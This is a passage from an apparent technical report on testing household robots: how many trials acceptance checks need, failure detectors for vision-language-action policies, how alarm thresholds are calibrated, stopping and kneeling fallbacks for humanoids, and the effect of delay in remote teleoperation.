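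Suppose an operator wants to show that a robot completes a chore at least 95% of the time in a particular home. As with missions without an injury, the operator needs a run so long that a less reliable robot would rarely achieve it. Fifty-nine successes are enough, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$, just under 5%. One failure raises the requirement to 93 trials. Shorter runs of successes support weaker conclusions:

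| Successes in a row | Success rate shown with 95% confidence | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | At least 55% | 50 minutes |
| 10 | At least 74% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | At least 86% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 59 | At least 95% | 9 hours 50 minutes |
| 299 | At least 99% | 50 hours |

Folding is quick enough to test this way. At Memo's median time of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, 59 folds take about two hours and ten minutes. But tidying a living room and scattering the toys again might take ten minutes, so running 59 trials of each of six such chores would take 59 hours in every home. Liao and colleagues observe that even research papers usually report fewer than 15 trials per task.

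The test is also hard to pass. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row, so it would fail on the first try in almost half of the homes where it works that well. And 59 trials on one sunny afternoon, with the same toys, are weak evidence of how the robot will perform on a dark morning in January.

A much shorter test can still catch a home where the robot works badly. Suppose the operator runs ten trials and accepts up to two failures. A robot that succeeds only half the time in that home would fail this test about 95% of the time, while a robot that succeeds 95% of the time would pass it 99% of the time. Passing doesn't prove that the robot is reliable, so the short test makes sense where the developer already has good results from many other homes and wants to know whether this one is an exception.

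Neither test provides much evidence about rare harm. A robot that injured someone once in 1,000 chores would have a 94% chance of completing 59 trials without an injury. The operator could learn more about safety from the trials by also recording near misses and contact forces, and by using a padded dummy in place of a child.

### Choosing the most useful trials

With time for only a few trials, an operator should avoid repeating ones whose outcome is easy to guess. If the robot has picked up a cup at two spots 10 cm apart, a test halfway between them will probably add little. Liao and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure for choosing tests. They describe each test by its settings $x$, such as the object's position and the table's height. After 30 randomly chosen tests, a statistical model predicts the robot's score for every untested combination, with an uncertainty $\sigma_t(x)$.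 In the simplest version, the next test is the one with the most uncertain prediction:

$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \sigma_t(x)$$

A person sets up and runs that test, and the model updates its predictions. Other versions choose the test that should most improve the predictions overall.

To measure how much time the procedure saves, Liao and colleagues first ran a policy based on π0, a forerunner of π0.5, through every feasible combination of 121 object positions, three table heights and three camera positions. Across three tasks, this took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, or 39 hours. They then used the recorded results to simulate choosing tests one by one. Within a limit of 100 trials, the procedure typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

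The robot's score depended most on where the object was, even though the unfamiliar positions were only about 15 cm from familiar ones. Camera position mattered slightly less and table height least, though the height changed by only an inch. The combined effect of several changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects. If this also holds in homes, an operator could test a high counter and an unfamiliar object position separately, then estimate their combined effect. Such estimates may well fail for clutter, since a kettle in front of a glass matters much more if the glass is also near the wall.

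Even with this saving, the method isn't practical for each home, because the 30 random tests alone are more than most households would put up with. A developer could instead run the procedure in its own test kitchens, where a hundred trials are feasible, and use the results to pick the ten most informative tests for a customer's home. The operator should not report the share of successes in those ten tests as the robot's success rate, because the procedure deliberately picks unusual conditions. For the same reason, the ten tests can't count towards the 59.

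The procedure also searches for uncertainty about task performance, not about danger. In one task, a robot that dropped a pot's lid on the table earned more points than one still holding it. An operator concerned about safety would also need to score each test by peak force or damage.

### What companies do before a delivery

Sunday relies on results from other homes. It tested an earlier model, ACT-1, by having the robot clear dining tables in Airbnb rentals with "zero environment-specific training". 周 reports that Sunday also did not retrain Memo for the homes in its autumn 2026 trial.

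The evidence for this is a large evaluation of folding in unseen homes, in which the robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts. As with Figure's 30 homes, the robot could have done much worse in one home than it did on average. If the attempts had been spread evenly over ten homes and all seven failures had happened in one, the robot's success rate there would have been about 91%.

1X's NEO comes with "basic autonomy" and improves over time. For harder chores, customers can book sessions with a remote employee. These sessions could also serve as acceptance trials if 1X set a pass mark in advance and counted every intervention as a failure. The employee would also need to see enough of the room to notice a child coming in.

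### When to check again

A home may change a lot in the months after it passes a check. Yu and colleagues warn that a scan becomes out of date when the layout changes substantially, and they recommend rescanning busy spaces for safety. The robot's own work can also outdate the scan. Mobi-π assumes that nothing moves, so its model of the room is slightly wrong once the robot has closed a drawer or shifted a chair.

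Repeating every check whenever someone moves a chair would be impractical. With Mobi-π, the scan, the model and the search take about 26 minutes in total. To save time, the robot could compare its current view with the stored one before each chore and request a new scan only if they differ a lot. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar approach as future work, in which the robot updates its own model when the room no longer matches it.

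Such a comparison would miss some of the most important changes. When parents bring home a new baby, the kitchen looks the same to the camera, but the robot must now stay away from someone who can't move aside. Months later the baby starts to crawl, and the floor limits need another look too. The household has to report changes like these, so the operator should ask about events that people easily recognise:

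| Event | Why it matters | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or rearranged furniture | Routes and standing places may no longer work | Scan, and a few trials of the affected chores |
| A baby, a frail relative or a pet moves in | The same contact could do more harm | Limits on speed, objects and rooms |
| Guests stay overnight | They don't know how the robot behaves | A short explanation, or pause the robot |
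| The robot starts working at night | The camera images change | Trials at that hour |
| A new camera or gripper | The robot's view or reach changes | Standing places and trials |
| An update to the policy | Earlier trials tested a different program | The developer's own tests, then a few at home |

Policy updates are the hardest to handle because they can come every week. Even ten ten-minute trials would take more than an hour and a half of the family's time after every update, so the developer would have to do most of the testing itself, perhaps in virtual copies of customers' homes for navigation and in test kitchens for handling objects. Customers would have to agree to let the company keep scans of their homes, which may show their faces and documents. Yu and colleagues' system avoids part of this privacy problem by running entirely on local computers, but a company that wanted to test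 an update on a thousand homes before release would probably need the scans in one place.

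## How can a robot detect during a task that it is outside what it learned?

A failure detector is a program that monitors a robot's policy as it runs and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. In small tests on real robots, the best recent detectors caught most failures, and some add only about a millisecond to each decision. Those tests used rearranged objects or unfamiliar tasks, but not unfamiliar homes. Checks before work starts can show that a kitchen is too dark, but not that a glass will slip an hour later.

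The policy's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it is failing. OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, chooses its movements from a fixed list much as a language model chooses words, so a monitor can read the probability the model gave to each choice. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four alarms based on these probabilities in simulated household tasks. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that set off no alarm, was 49 to 53%, compared with the 50% that tossing a coin would give.

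### Distance from the training data

A detector can measure how much the robot's current situation differs from its training data. Detectors usually compare features, the numbers that the policy's network computes as it turns an image into a movement. Comparing camera images directly works badly because a shadow changes thousands of pixels without changing the task.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use the features just before the network's last layer. Their version of π0.5 plans 20 steps of movement at a time and computes 1,024 features for each step. After training, a computer runs all the training images through the policy once. For each step $i$, it records the average features $\mu_i$ and their covariance $\Sigma_i$, which describes how much the features vary and which ones rise and fall together. When the robot later makes an observation $o$ with features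 $f_i(o)$, the detector computes

$$s(o) = \max_i\; (f_i(o) - \mu_i)^\top\, \Sigma_i^{-1}\, (f_i(o) - \mu_i)$$

The expression after "max" is the squared Mahalanobis distance. For a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, squared. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 16 is three standard deviations away and scores $3^2 = 9$. Because the score uses the maximum, one strange step is enough to raise it.

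With several features, the distance can also reveal unusual combinations. Suppose one feature tracked how large a glass looked and another its vertical position in the image. In training, glasses that looked large were close to the robot and so appeared low in the image. If the camera is now lower than it was in the laboratory, a close glass still looks large but appears higher in the image. Each value alone is ordinary, but the combination is rare, so the distance is large. The calculation is the same for real features, though they seldom have such clear meanings.

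π0.5 builds each plan from random noise, which would also change the features. Seligmann and colleagues always use the same noise for the detector, so that the score changes only with what the robot observes.

This method doesn't need recordings of failures, but it needs the policy's training data, which an outside operator may not have. Preparation took about an hour. In use, the complete VLA-FAIL system, which also checks the robot's plans, raised π0.5's planning time from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

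### Plans that keep changing

Like π0.7, most VLAs switch to a new plan before finishing the old one. Successive plans therefore overlap, and in a familiar situation the overlapping steps are roughly the same. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy may plan to pass a kettle on the left and, a moment later, on the right.

The second half of VLA-FAIL measures this disagreement as the average gap between the hand positions in the old and new plans. It divides that gap by how far the hand is due to move, because a 1 cm change matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a wide swing. It then smooths the result over time, since a single change of plan may be sensible.

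VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the distance or the disagreement is too high, and Seligmann and colleagues' tests show why it uses both. When π0.5 stacked small blocks on a real table, disagreement between plans caught 82% of the failures and distance only 3%. When a smaller VLA put cubes in a drawer, distance caught 96% and disagreement 40%. The researchers observed that disagreement works well when a policy in an unfamiliar situation makes the robot move jerkily, while distance tends to work better when the robot keeps repeating a failed action.

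Comparing single plans has a weakness. If a policy has learned to pass an obstacle on either side, two plans may differ even though both are good. Sentinel, a detector described by Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford thesis, therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time. If $P_i$ is the batch drawn at the $i$-th planning moment, the score after $j$ moments is

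$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} D(P_{i-1}, P_i)$$

where $D$ measures how much the two batches differ over the steps they share. Two batches that each contain some left-hand and some right-hand plans count as similar. Because the score adds up over the run, slight but constant jitter eventually triggers an alarm too.

Drawing many plans is slow with a large VLA. Seligmann and colleagues could apply this method only to recordings because it couldn't keep up with the robot. Their comparison of single plans needs less computation and also did better on nearly all the real tasks.

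### Watching for progress

A robot can fail even when its plans agree perfectly with one another, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests that mainly produced such failures, Sentinel's comparison of plans caught only 44% of them.

Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. The model receives a description of the task, a video of the run so far, the time elapsed and the time allowed, and assesses whether the robot is still on course. With it, Sentinel caught 93% of the failures in the same tests, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. In a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrongly flagged every successful run when it was given only the latest image, but only 9% of them when it was given the video.

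Agia also tested Sentinel on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair into place, with some starting positions outside the training demonstrations. In ten failed runs, the comparison of plans caught eight failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. Because the test included only ten failures, we can be 95% confident only that Sentinel catches at least 74% of such failures.

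GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. Park and colleagues also ran a smaller model on their own hardware. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement and reached a balanced accuracy of 71% in simulation. Newer models would probably be more accurate, but a monitor that takes seconds is suited to detecting a stalled robot, not a sudden collision.

### Learning from failed runs

Some detectors are trained to recognize failure. SAFE, introduced in 2025, is a small network that uses the policy's internal features to compute a failure score at every moment. Developers train it on runs labelled as successes or failures.

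Park and colleagues point out that because each label covers a whole run, SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure. If a robot puts away three plates and drops the fourth, most of the "failure" examples from that run show the robot working correctly.

Park and colleagues' own detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same labels but looks for the moment that matters. It compares a failed run with a successful one and trains the network to reduce

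$$\max\left(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the score at time $t$ and $m$ is a chosen margin. The expression reaches zero once the highest score in the failed run exceeds the highest score in the successful run by at least $m$. The network can therefore give low scores to the three safely stored plates. A second part of the training finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and pushes the average after it above the average before it. Nobody has to mark when the failure began.

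The researchers tested Hide-and-Seek on a real arm running π0.5, with four tasks involving cubes and four involving toy kitchen objects. In each group, they trained the detector on three tasks and tested it on the fourth as well. On the unseen tasks, its balanced accuracy was 91% for the cubes and 97% for the kitchen objects, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 68% and 63%, but it differed from the one in VLA-FAIL, so these results don't show whether Hide-and-Seek is better than VLA-FAIL. Each test on an unseen task used only 40 runs.

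Training a classifier requires examples of failed runs as well as successful ones. The arm produced 120 failed runs by itself, which did little harm because it was handling cubes and a toy duck. A developer would need a simulator or a lot of protective equipment to collect as many failures with wine glasses or hot drinks.

| System | What it monitors | Data it needs | Real-robot test | What was unfamiliar |
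|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-FAIL | Distance from training data; disagreement between plans | Training data and successful runs | Six tabletop tasks | Objects and their positions |
| Sentinel | Disagreement between batches of plans; progress on video | Successful runs and a task description | Pushing a chair | Chair positions |
| SAFE | Internal features, with a classifier | Successful and failed runs | The same arm as Hide-and-Seek | Two of eight tasks |
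| Hide-and-Seek | Internal features, with a classifier | Successful and failed runs | Eight tabletop tasks | Two of eight tasks |

### Setting the alarm threshold

All of these detectors except the vision-language model produce a score and need a threshold above which they raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from past runs so that a chosen error rate holds if new runs resemble the old ones.

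Suppose a developer has recorded 50 successful runs and will accept false alarms in 10% of successful runs. The developer notes the highest score in each run and sorts these 50 numbers from smallest to largest. With $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the number in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 51 \times 0.9 \rceil = 46$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm sounds if the score in a new run exceeds the 46th smallest number.

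This works because, if the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51 old and new scores. The run causes a false alarm only if its highest score ranks in the top five, which has a probability of $5/51 \approx 9.8\%$.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, and it covers a whole run, however many times the detector checks during it. But it holds only on average over the sets of 50 runs the developer might have recorded. In nine out of ten such sets, the true false-alarm rate will lie between about 4% and 17%.

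This conformal calibration does not limit how many failures the detector misses. All 50 runs were successful, so they give no information about scores in failed runs. A detector that produced random scores, calibrated the same way, would also raise false alarms in only about 10% of successful runs, but it would catch only about 10% of failures. Agia notes that a guarantee about detecting failures would also require failed runs.

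Small calibration sets also make the threshold sensitive to outliers. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 runs and a 5% target, for which the formula gives $k = \lceil 21 \times 0.95 \rceil = 20$, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. One clumsy but successful run can raise the threshold so much that the detector misses most failures. The researchers attribute some of their low detection rates to such outliers. Across six tasks and two policies, VLA-FAIL caught between 33% and 100% of failures.

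The false alarm rate also exceeded the target, reaching 33% when π0.5 put cubes in a drawer. VLA-FAIL combines two detectors, each with a 5% target, so a combined rate of up to 10% would be unsurprising. The small calibration set may explain some of the excess above 10%.

SAFE and Hide-and-Seek let the threshold change during a run, because scores in successful runs vary more at some stages than at others. In simulated tests on unseen tasks with the policy π0, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 89% with a changing threshold and 70% with a constant one. A changing threshold suits tasks that take about the same time on every run. Seligmann and colleagues avoided it because their drawer runs varied too much in length.

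### When the home differs from the calibration runs

The guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, which they may not in a new home. If every counter there is darker than in the calibration runs, all the scores may rise, including those of runs that go well.

A detector's false-alarm rate can rise sharply when objects change, as Agia found in a simulated box-closing task. He set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of successful runs with familiar boxes would trigger an alarm, then changed the size and shape of the boxes. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors based on distance in image features flagged all of those successes, while the comparison of plans flagged 7%. The unfamiliar boxes looked different, but the policy's plans stayed consistent when it could handle them.

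In a home, a detector like those three might stop the robot because of a new tablecloth. It can also miss a failure if unfamiliar conditions lower the scores of failed runs, or if the threshold is too high for those conditions. This error is harder to notice because the detector gives no warning and the household assumes that all is well.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to make the calibration runs more like the conditions the robot will meet. They add distracting objects or clutter to the scene, reword the instruction, or do both, then have the robot attempt the task again. They add the new runs to the data for training a SAFE classifier and to the data for setting its threshold.

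They tested the result on a real arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. They averaged it over nine false-alarm targets from 10% to 90%:

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
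| π0-FAST, a variant of π0 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Raising an alarm on every run would be useless in a home. It scores well here because about 60% of the test runs failed and F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left without an alarm. Still, a detector that scores lower than this, as SAFECAST does with π0, is missing many failures.

Low false-alarm targets matter most to a household, and the results for π0 are worse at those targets. At a 10% target, SAFE had an F1 score of 0.17 and caught roughly one failure in ten, while SAFECAST scored 0.30 and caught roughly one in five. Adding the altered runs to the training data but not the calibration data gave 0.45, or about one failure in three. A likely reason is that successful runs in altered scenes have higher scores, so including them in the calibration raises the threshold, which prevents some false alarms but misses more failures.

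Rajaprakash and colleagues compare SAFECAST with SAFE under the same unfamiliar conditions, so SAFECAST's gains don't show what share of the lost performance it recovers. They acknowledge that SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes unlike those they tried. In simulation, a larger mix of alterations, including new lighting and textures, generally worked less well than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

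In their tests with π0 on the real arm, a classifier trained in simulation, with a threshold set from real runs, had an average F1 score of 0.52. One trained and calibrated on a small set of real runs scored 0.48. For dangerous tasks, a developer could therefore train the classifier on simulated failures, such as breaking glasses, and use real runs only to set the threshold.

An operator could also calibrate the detector in the customer's home, so that the calibration runs would be much more like the robot's later runs there. A 10% target needs at least nine successful runs, which would take an hour and a half at ten minutes each. Fifty runs would take more than eight hours. The operator would have to recalibrate after a major change, such as new kitchen lighting.

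### How many alarms are right?

The share of correct alarms depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the detector. If a share $p$ of tasks fail, and the detector catches a share $r$ of the failures and raises false alarms in a share $a$ of the successes, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + a(1-p)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful tasks. If a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 5% of them, the detector catches 45 of the 50 failures and raises 95 false alarms, so only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct. If the robot fails 44% of tasks, as in Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in 30 unseen homes, about 88% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

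| Tasks that fail | Alarms per 1,000 tasks | Correct alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 452 | 88% | 44 |
| 20% | 260 | 69% | 20 |
| 5% | 140 | 32% | 5 |
| 1% | 108 | 8% | 1 |

As the robot improves and fails less often, a larger share of its alarms are false, even though the detector hasn't changed. If the robot did ten tasks a day and failed at 5% of them, a family would get about one false alarm a day and one correct alarm every two days. They might soon start dismissing alarms without looking.

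For 90% of the alarms to be correct at a 5% failure rate, the detector could raise only five false alarms in the 950 successful tasks, a rate of about 0.5%. Conformal calibration needs at least 199 successful runs to guarantee a rate that low. Raising the alarm threshold to reach that rate would probably make the detector miss more failures.

A false alarm is less disruptive if a remote employee can dismiss it in ten seconds than if the robot stops and waits for someone to come home. Developers should therefore choose the target false-alarm rate and the robot's response to an alarm together. They could also set a lower alarm threshold for carrying hot soup than for folding towels.

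### Confident failures

A robot's errors are hardest to detect when they are consistent and its behavior looks normal. If a lowered camera makes a glass seem too far away, each new plan may contain the same error, so the plans are consistent with one another. On video, the arm appears to reach for the glass normally until it hits the glass. Of the signals described above, distance from the training data is perhaps the most likely to give a warning, but only if the policy's features respond to the change of viewpoint.

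Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. For example, a robot asked for a funnel might smoothly pick up a lighter. Both objects could be familiar and both movements well practised, so neither the features nor the plans would look unusual. A vision-language model used as a monitor could detect the mistake if it were given the instruction. But most VLAs are built from such models, so the monitor may misinterpret a scene for the same reason as the policy.

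### Alarms that come too late

Agia describes Sentinel as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them. In the chair-pushing test, it took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure. That is soon enough to stop a robot from pushing a chair against a wall for a minute, but too late to save a glass falling from a 90 cm counter, which hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds.

Classifiers can sometimes warn of a failure before it begins. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark when the failure began in each simulated run, and human raters agreed with its choices 91% of the time. When Hide-and-Seek detected a failure, its alarm came on average 2 to 8% of the run's length before that moment, which would be about two to nine seconds in a two-minute chore. In its worst setting, one version of SAFE gave its alarm 27% of the run's length after the failure began, or more than half a minute late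 in the same chore.

These averages leave out the failures that a detector missed, so a detector that catches only the obvious ones can look fast. Seligmann and colleagues avoid this by counting a missed failure as detected at the end of the run. Lowering the threshold makes alarms come earlier but also produces more false alarms.

How often the detector runs also limits how quickly it can detect a failure. A detector that compares successive plans has to wait for a new plan, and π0.7 may take half a second to switch to one. The smoothing in VLA-FAIL adds further delay. Because of these delays, a failure detector can't replace a bumper or a force limit.

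### Detecting failure is different from detecting harm

Developers train and calibrate these detectors on runs labelled by whether the robot completed its task. The "unsafe successes" that Luo and colleagues counted would therefore be labelled "success". A classifier trained on such a run learns to give it a low score. If the run is in the calibration set, it also helps define what counts as normal.

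The opposite error, raising an alarm over a harmless failure, wastes people's attention. Even a good detector raises the same alarm when a robot misses a sock as when the robot is about to drop a pan on someone's foot, so whoever answers can't tell from the score how urgent the alarm is.

The tests of Sentinel, VLA-FAIL, Hide-and-Seek and SAFECAST measured how well the detectors recognised task failure, so their detection rates don't show how often they would prevent injuries. Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people. Developers could label runs by harm as well as by success, marking each broken object, hard contact or hazard left behind, and train a second classifier on those labels. Most of the examples would have to come from simulation. A vision-language model could also look for hazards, such as a blanket on a heater or a child near the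 arm, while it judges progress.

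## What should the robot do once something is wrong?

Stopping is the usual response to an alarm, but it can create a new danger. A humanoid falls over if someone cuts its power. An arm that freezes may keep a child's hand pinned against the worktop, and an arm that loses power may drop a pan. A robot that halts on the stairs blocks the way out. The right response therefore depends on what the robot is holding and who is nearby.

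### Why a humanoid can't just switch off

The emergency stop on a factory machine often cuts the power at once, which engineers call a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine comes to a controlled halt before losing power. Both suit a machine that stays still without power, but a walking robot can fall over. A humanoid is safe only while its balancing program keeps working, a problem that Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

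The US company Agility Robotics ran into the problem with Digit, its humanoid for warehouses and factories. The company's *Built for the Real World* describes an early version that relied on a safety controller outside its body and fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility later put a safety computer on the robot and added a category 1 stop.

Stopping too abruptly can also topple a humanoid, and one with a foot in the air has to finish its step first. Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, found that a Unitree G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Delays in the sensor, the controller and the wireless link brought the worst case to about 1.1 seconds. When they cut the link in four different ways, three times each, the robot stopped without falling every time. With only twelve trials, though, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%.

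Sometimes a humanoid is moving too fast to stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes Safe-Stop, a system trained to recognise this. It estimates how likely a stop is to succeed and how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for five readings in a row (a tenth of a second). Otherwise its joints switch to damping, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up.

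In one set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have failed if the robot had always tried to stay upright. Safe-Stop wrongly approved only 31 of those, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. The robot would deliberately fall 2,257 times to avoid 766 failed stops. That is worthwhile only if a damped fall does less than about a third as much harm as a failed stop ($766/2257 \approx 0.34$), and the experiments didn't compare the harm from the two.

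The evidence from the real robot is weaker. Long and colleagues made 30 attempts with each of five motions. The robot failed 28 times in the hardest motion and one to three times in each of the three easiest, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the fifth. The researchers had no record of the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the estimates made by the system they were testing.

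A lower walking speed helps with any fallback. In a larger simulated test with unfamiliar starting positions, more than 94% of stops succeeded at speeds below 2 metres per second. The success rate fell at higher speeds, which a home robot has little reason to reach.

### Choosing a fallback

| Response | Danger it removes | Danger it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The motors can no longer push | A humanoid falls, or an arm sags or drops its load |
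| Freeze | The arm stops approaching | A trapped hand stays trapped, or the robot blocks an exit |
| Back away | A trapped person gets free | The robot hits someone behind it |
| Put the object down | The robot has nothing left to drop | The robot must keep moving, and may leave a knife within a child's reach |
| Sit or kneel | Any fall is shorter | Folding legs can pinch, and the robot becomes a low obstacle |
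| Call a person | Someone can judge the situation | Help may arrive late or not at all |

Putting the bowl down looks like the best choice for a robot carrying soup, but it is also the hardest, because the robot has to find a clear surface and place the bowl there using the same cameras and policy that may have caused the alarm. Backing away can be simpler, because an arm can retrace the path it has just taken. That path was clear a moment ago, but a child may have stepped into it since.

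A fixed emergency posture may also be unsuitable for what the robot is holding. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), the robot ends up standing with both feet on the floor and both arms raised alongside its body. That posture is stable, but a robot carrying a bowl of soup could tip it while moving into position.

Developers must also decide when the robot may start again. Ding and colleagues' robot stays still until a person has cleared the area and confirmed the restart. In a home, this rule would protect someone who reaches in to free a stuck sock, but it could also leave the robot standing in a doorway until the family comes home.

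### Planning so that a failure does less damage

A robot can also reduce the harm from a failure before it happens, for example by carrying a hot drink on the side away from a person it passes. *Failing Gracefully* turns this idea into a score based on what a failure at each moment would hit and how bad that would be. The method assumes that the robot will fail at some point without warning, so it doesn't estimate how likely a failure is.

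For a robot in state $x_t$, the score adds up every pairing of a part of the robot or its load, $r_j$, with a person or object nearby, $e_i$:

$$I(x_t) = \sum_j \sum_i P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid \text{failure})\; S(e_i, r_j)$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the failure harms $e_i$, and $S$ is the severity of that harm. A planner would then choose the path that minimises

$$\sum_t \left[\, V(x_t, x_{t-1}) + w\, I(x_t) \,\right]$$

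where $V$ is the cost of each movement and $w$ sets how much efficiency the robot gives up for safety.

To estimate $P_t$, the program draws a box around each object and measures how much the boxes overlap when seen from above. Suppose a bowl of soup fills a 20 cm square and a toddler below it fills a 30 cm square, with an overlap of 100 cm². The program divides the overlap by each area and keeps the larger result, which is $100/400 = 25\%$. With a severity of 10, the impact is 2.5. If the bowl moves sideways until the boxes no longer overlap, the impact drops to zero, even though splashing soup could still reach the child.

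The researchers also built FailBench, a simulator that can introduce faults such as dead or loose joints, drifting sensors and failing grippers. Their own test covered only dropped objects. A simulated arm carried a block over a table along four different paths, past objects with a severity of 10 or 2. They ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run:

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total with $w = 1$ | Harm in simulation |
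|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The score correctly identified the safest and most harmful paths, but it greatly understated the difference between them. Path 2 had less than twice the predicted harm of path 4, but about 20 times the harm in simulation. Path 2 also had the lowest total with $w = 1$, so a planner using that weight would have chosen the most harmful path. With $w = 2$, the planner would have chosen path 3, which did one-fourteenth as much harm.

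Each path had only about 15 drops, so a few unlucky drops may explain part of the mismatch. The geometry also leaves out how objects bounce and roll. The researchers scored paths that an ordinary planner had already produced and left building the score into a planner for future work.

A simulator can't show how often a real gripper drops things, or how a person will move when it does. The method also depends on identifying every object and judging how easily it could be damaged or hurt. The researchers set the severities by hand and suggest that a vision-language model could estimate them in a real home. Such a model could miss a sleeping cat under a blanket, and the planner would then treat the blanket as a safe place to drop a pan.

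### Agility's kneeling humanoid

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot it designed to work near people without a fence. When the robot detects someone, it responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to a company press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The robot also gives light and sound signals before it moves, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

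Kneeling makes sense for a robot that can't safely switch off. It lowers the robot's centre of mass, and halving the height of the centre of mass halves the energy of a fall. A kneeling robot may also be stable enough to stay upright if it loses power, though Agility's account includes no test results for this.

The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its earlier models worked behind barriers, so those hours are good evidence of reliability but not of safety around people. It would be more useful to know how often Digit 5 fails to detect someone, how long it takes to kneel, and whether it can kneel while carrying its maximum load of 50 pounds (23 kg).

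A robot that knelt whenever someone came close would get little done in a family kitchen. A kneeling robot is also at a toddler's height, and its folding legs could trap small fingers. Agility presents Digit 5 as a robot for sharing a workspace "at a safe distance", not as a home robot, and argues that homes will require more advanced technology and much more evidence. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027 and that a human manager will be able to stop it with a handheld safety pendant. In a home, the pendant might be out of reach when someone needs it.

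### Handing control to a person

A remote operator can solve problems that the robot's policy cannot, such as a drawer that opens the wrong way. In *Teleopit* (2026), the operator turns the robot's camera by turning their own head. The operator cannot see anything outside the camera's view, including a child behind the robot.

The operator always sees the past, and each command takes time to arrive. If the arm moves at speed $v$, it travels

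$$d = v\,(t_{\text{video}} + t_{\text{reaction}} + t_{\text{command}})$$

before it begins to respond. Take an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, a delay of 0.05 seconds in each direction and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The total is 0.3 seconds, and the arm covers 15 cm. A child's hand 10 cm away would already have been hit.

That example assumes a fast connection and an operator who is already watching. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) reports median one-way delays of up to 0.39 seconds for commands and 0.52 seconds for video. If both delays applied at once, the same arm would travel 56 cm. The surgical operators still reached their target in 53 of 54 attempts on one robot, so a task that allows slow, careful movement can still succeed despite long delays.

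Delay does more harm when the task demands quick reactions. In *ExtremControl* (2026), operators controlling a humanoid returned 80% of ping-pong balls, but only 20% with added delay. Added delay only slowed cube stacking, from 7.6 seconds to 10.1.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot with delays of up to half a second. Speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. They suggest a maximum delay of 0.4 seconds, which is roughly where people stopped slowing down any further. People were already driving worse by then, so a home robot should have a stricter limit.

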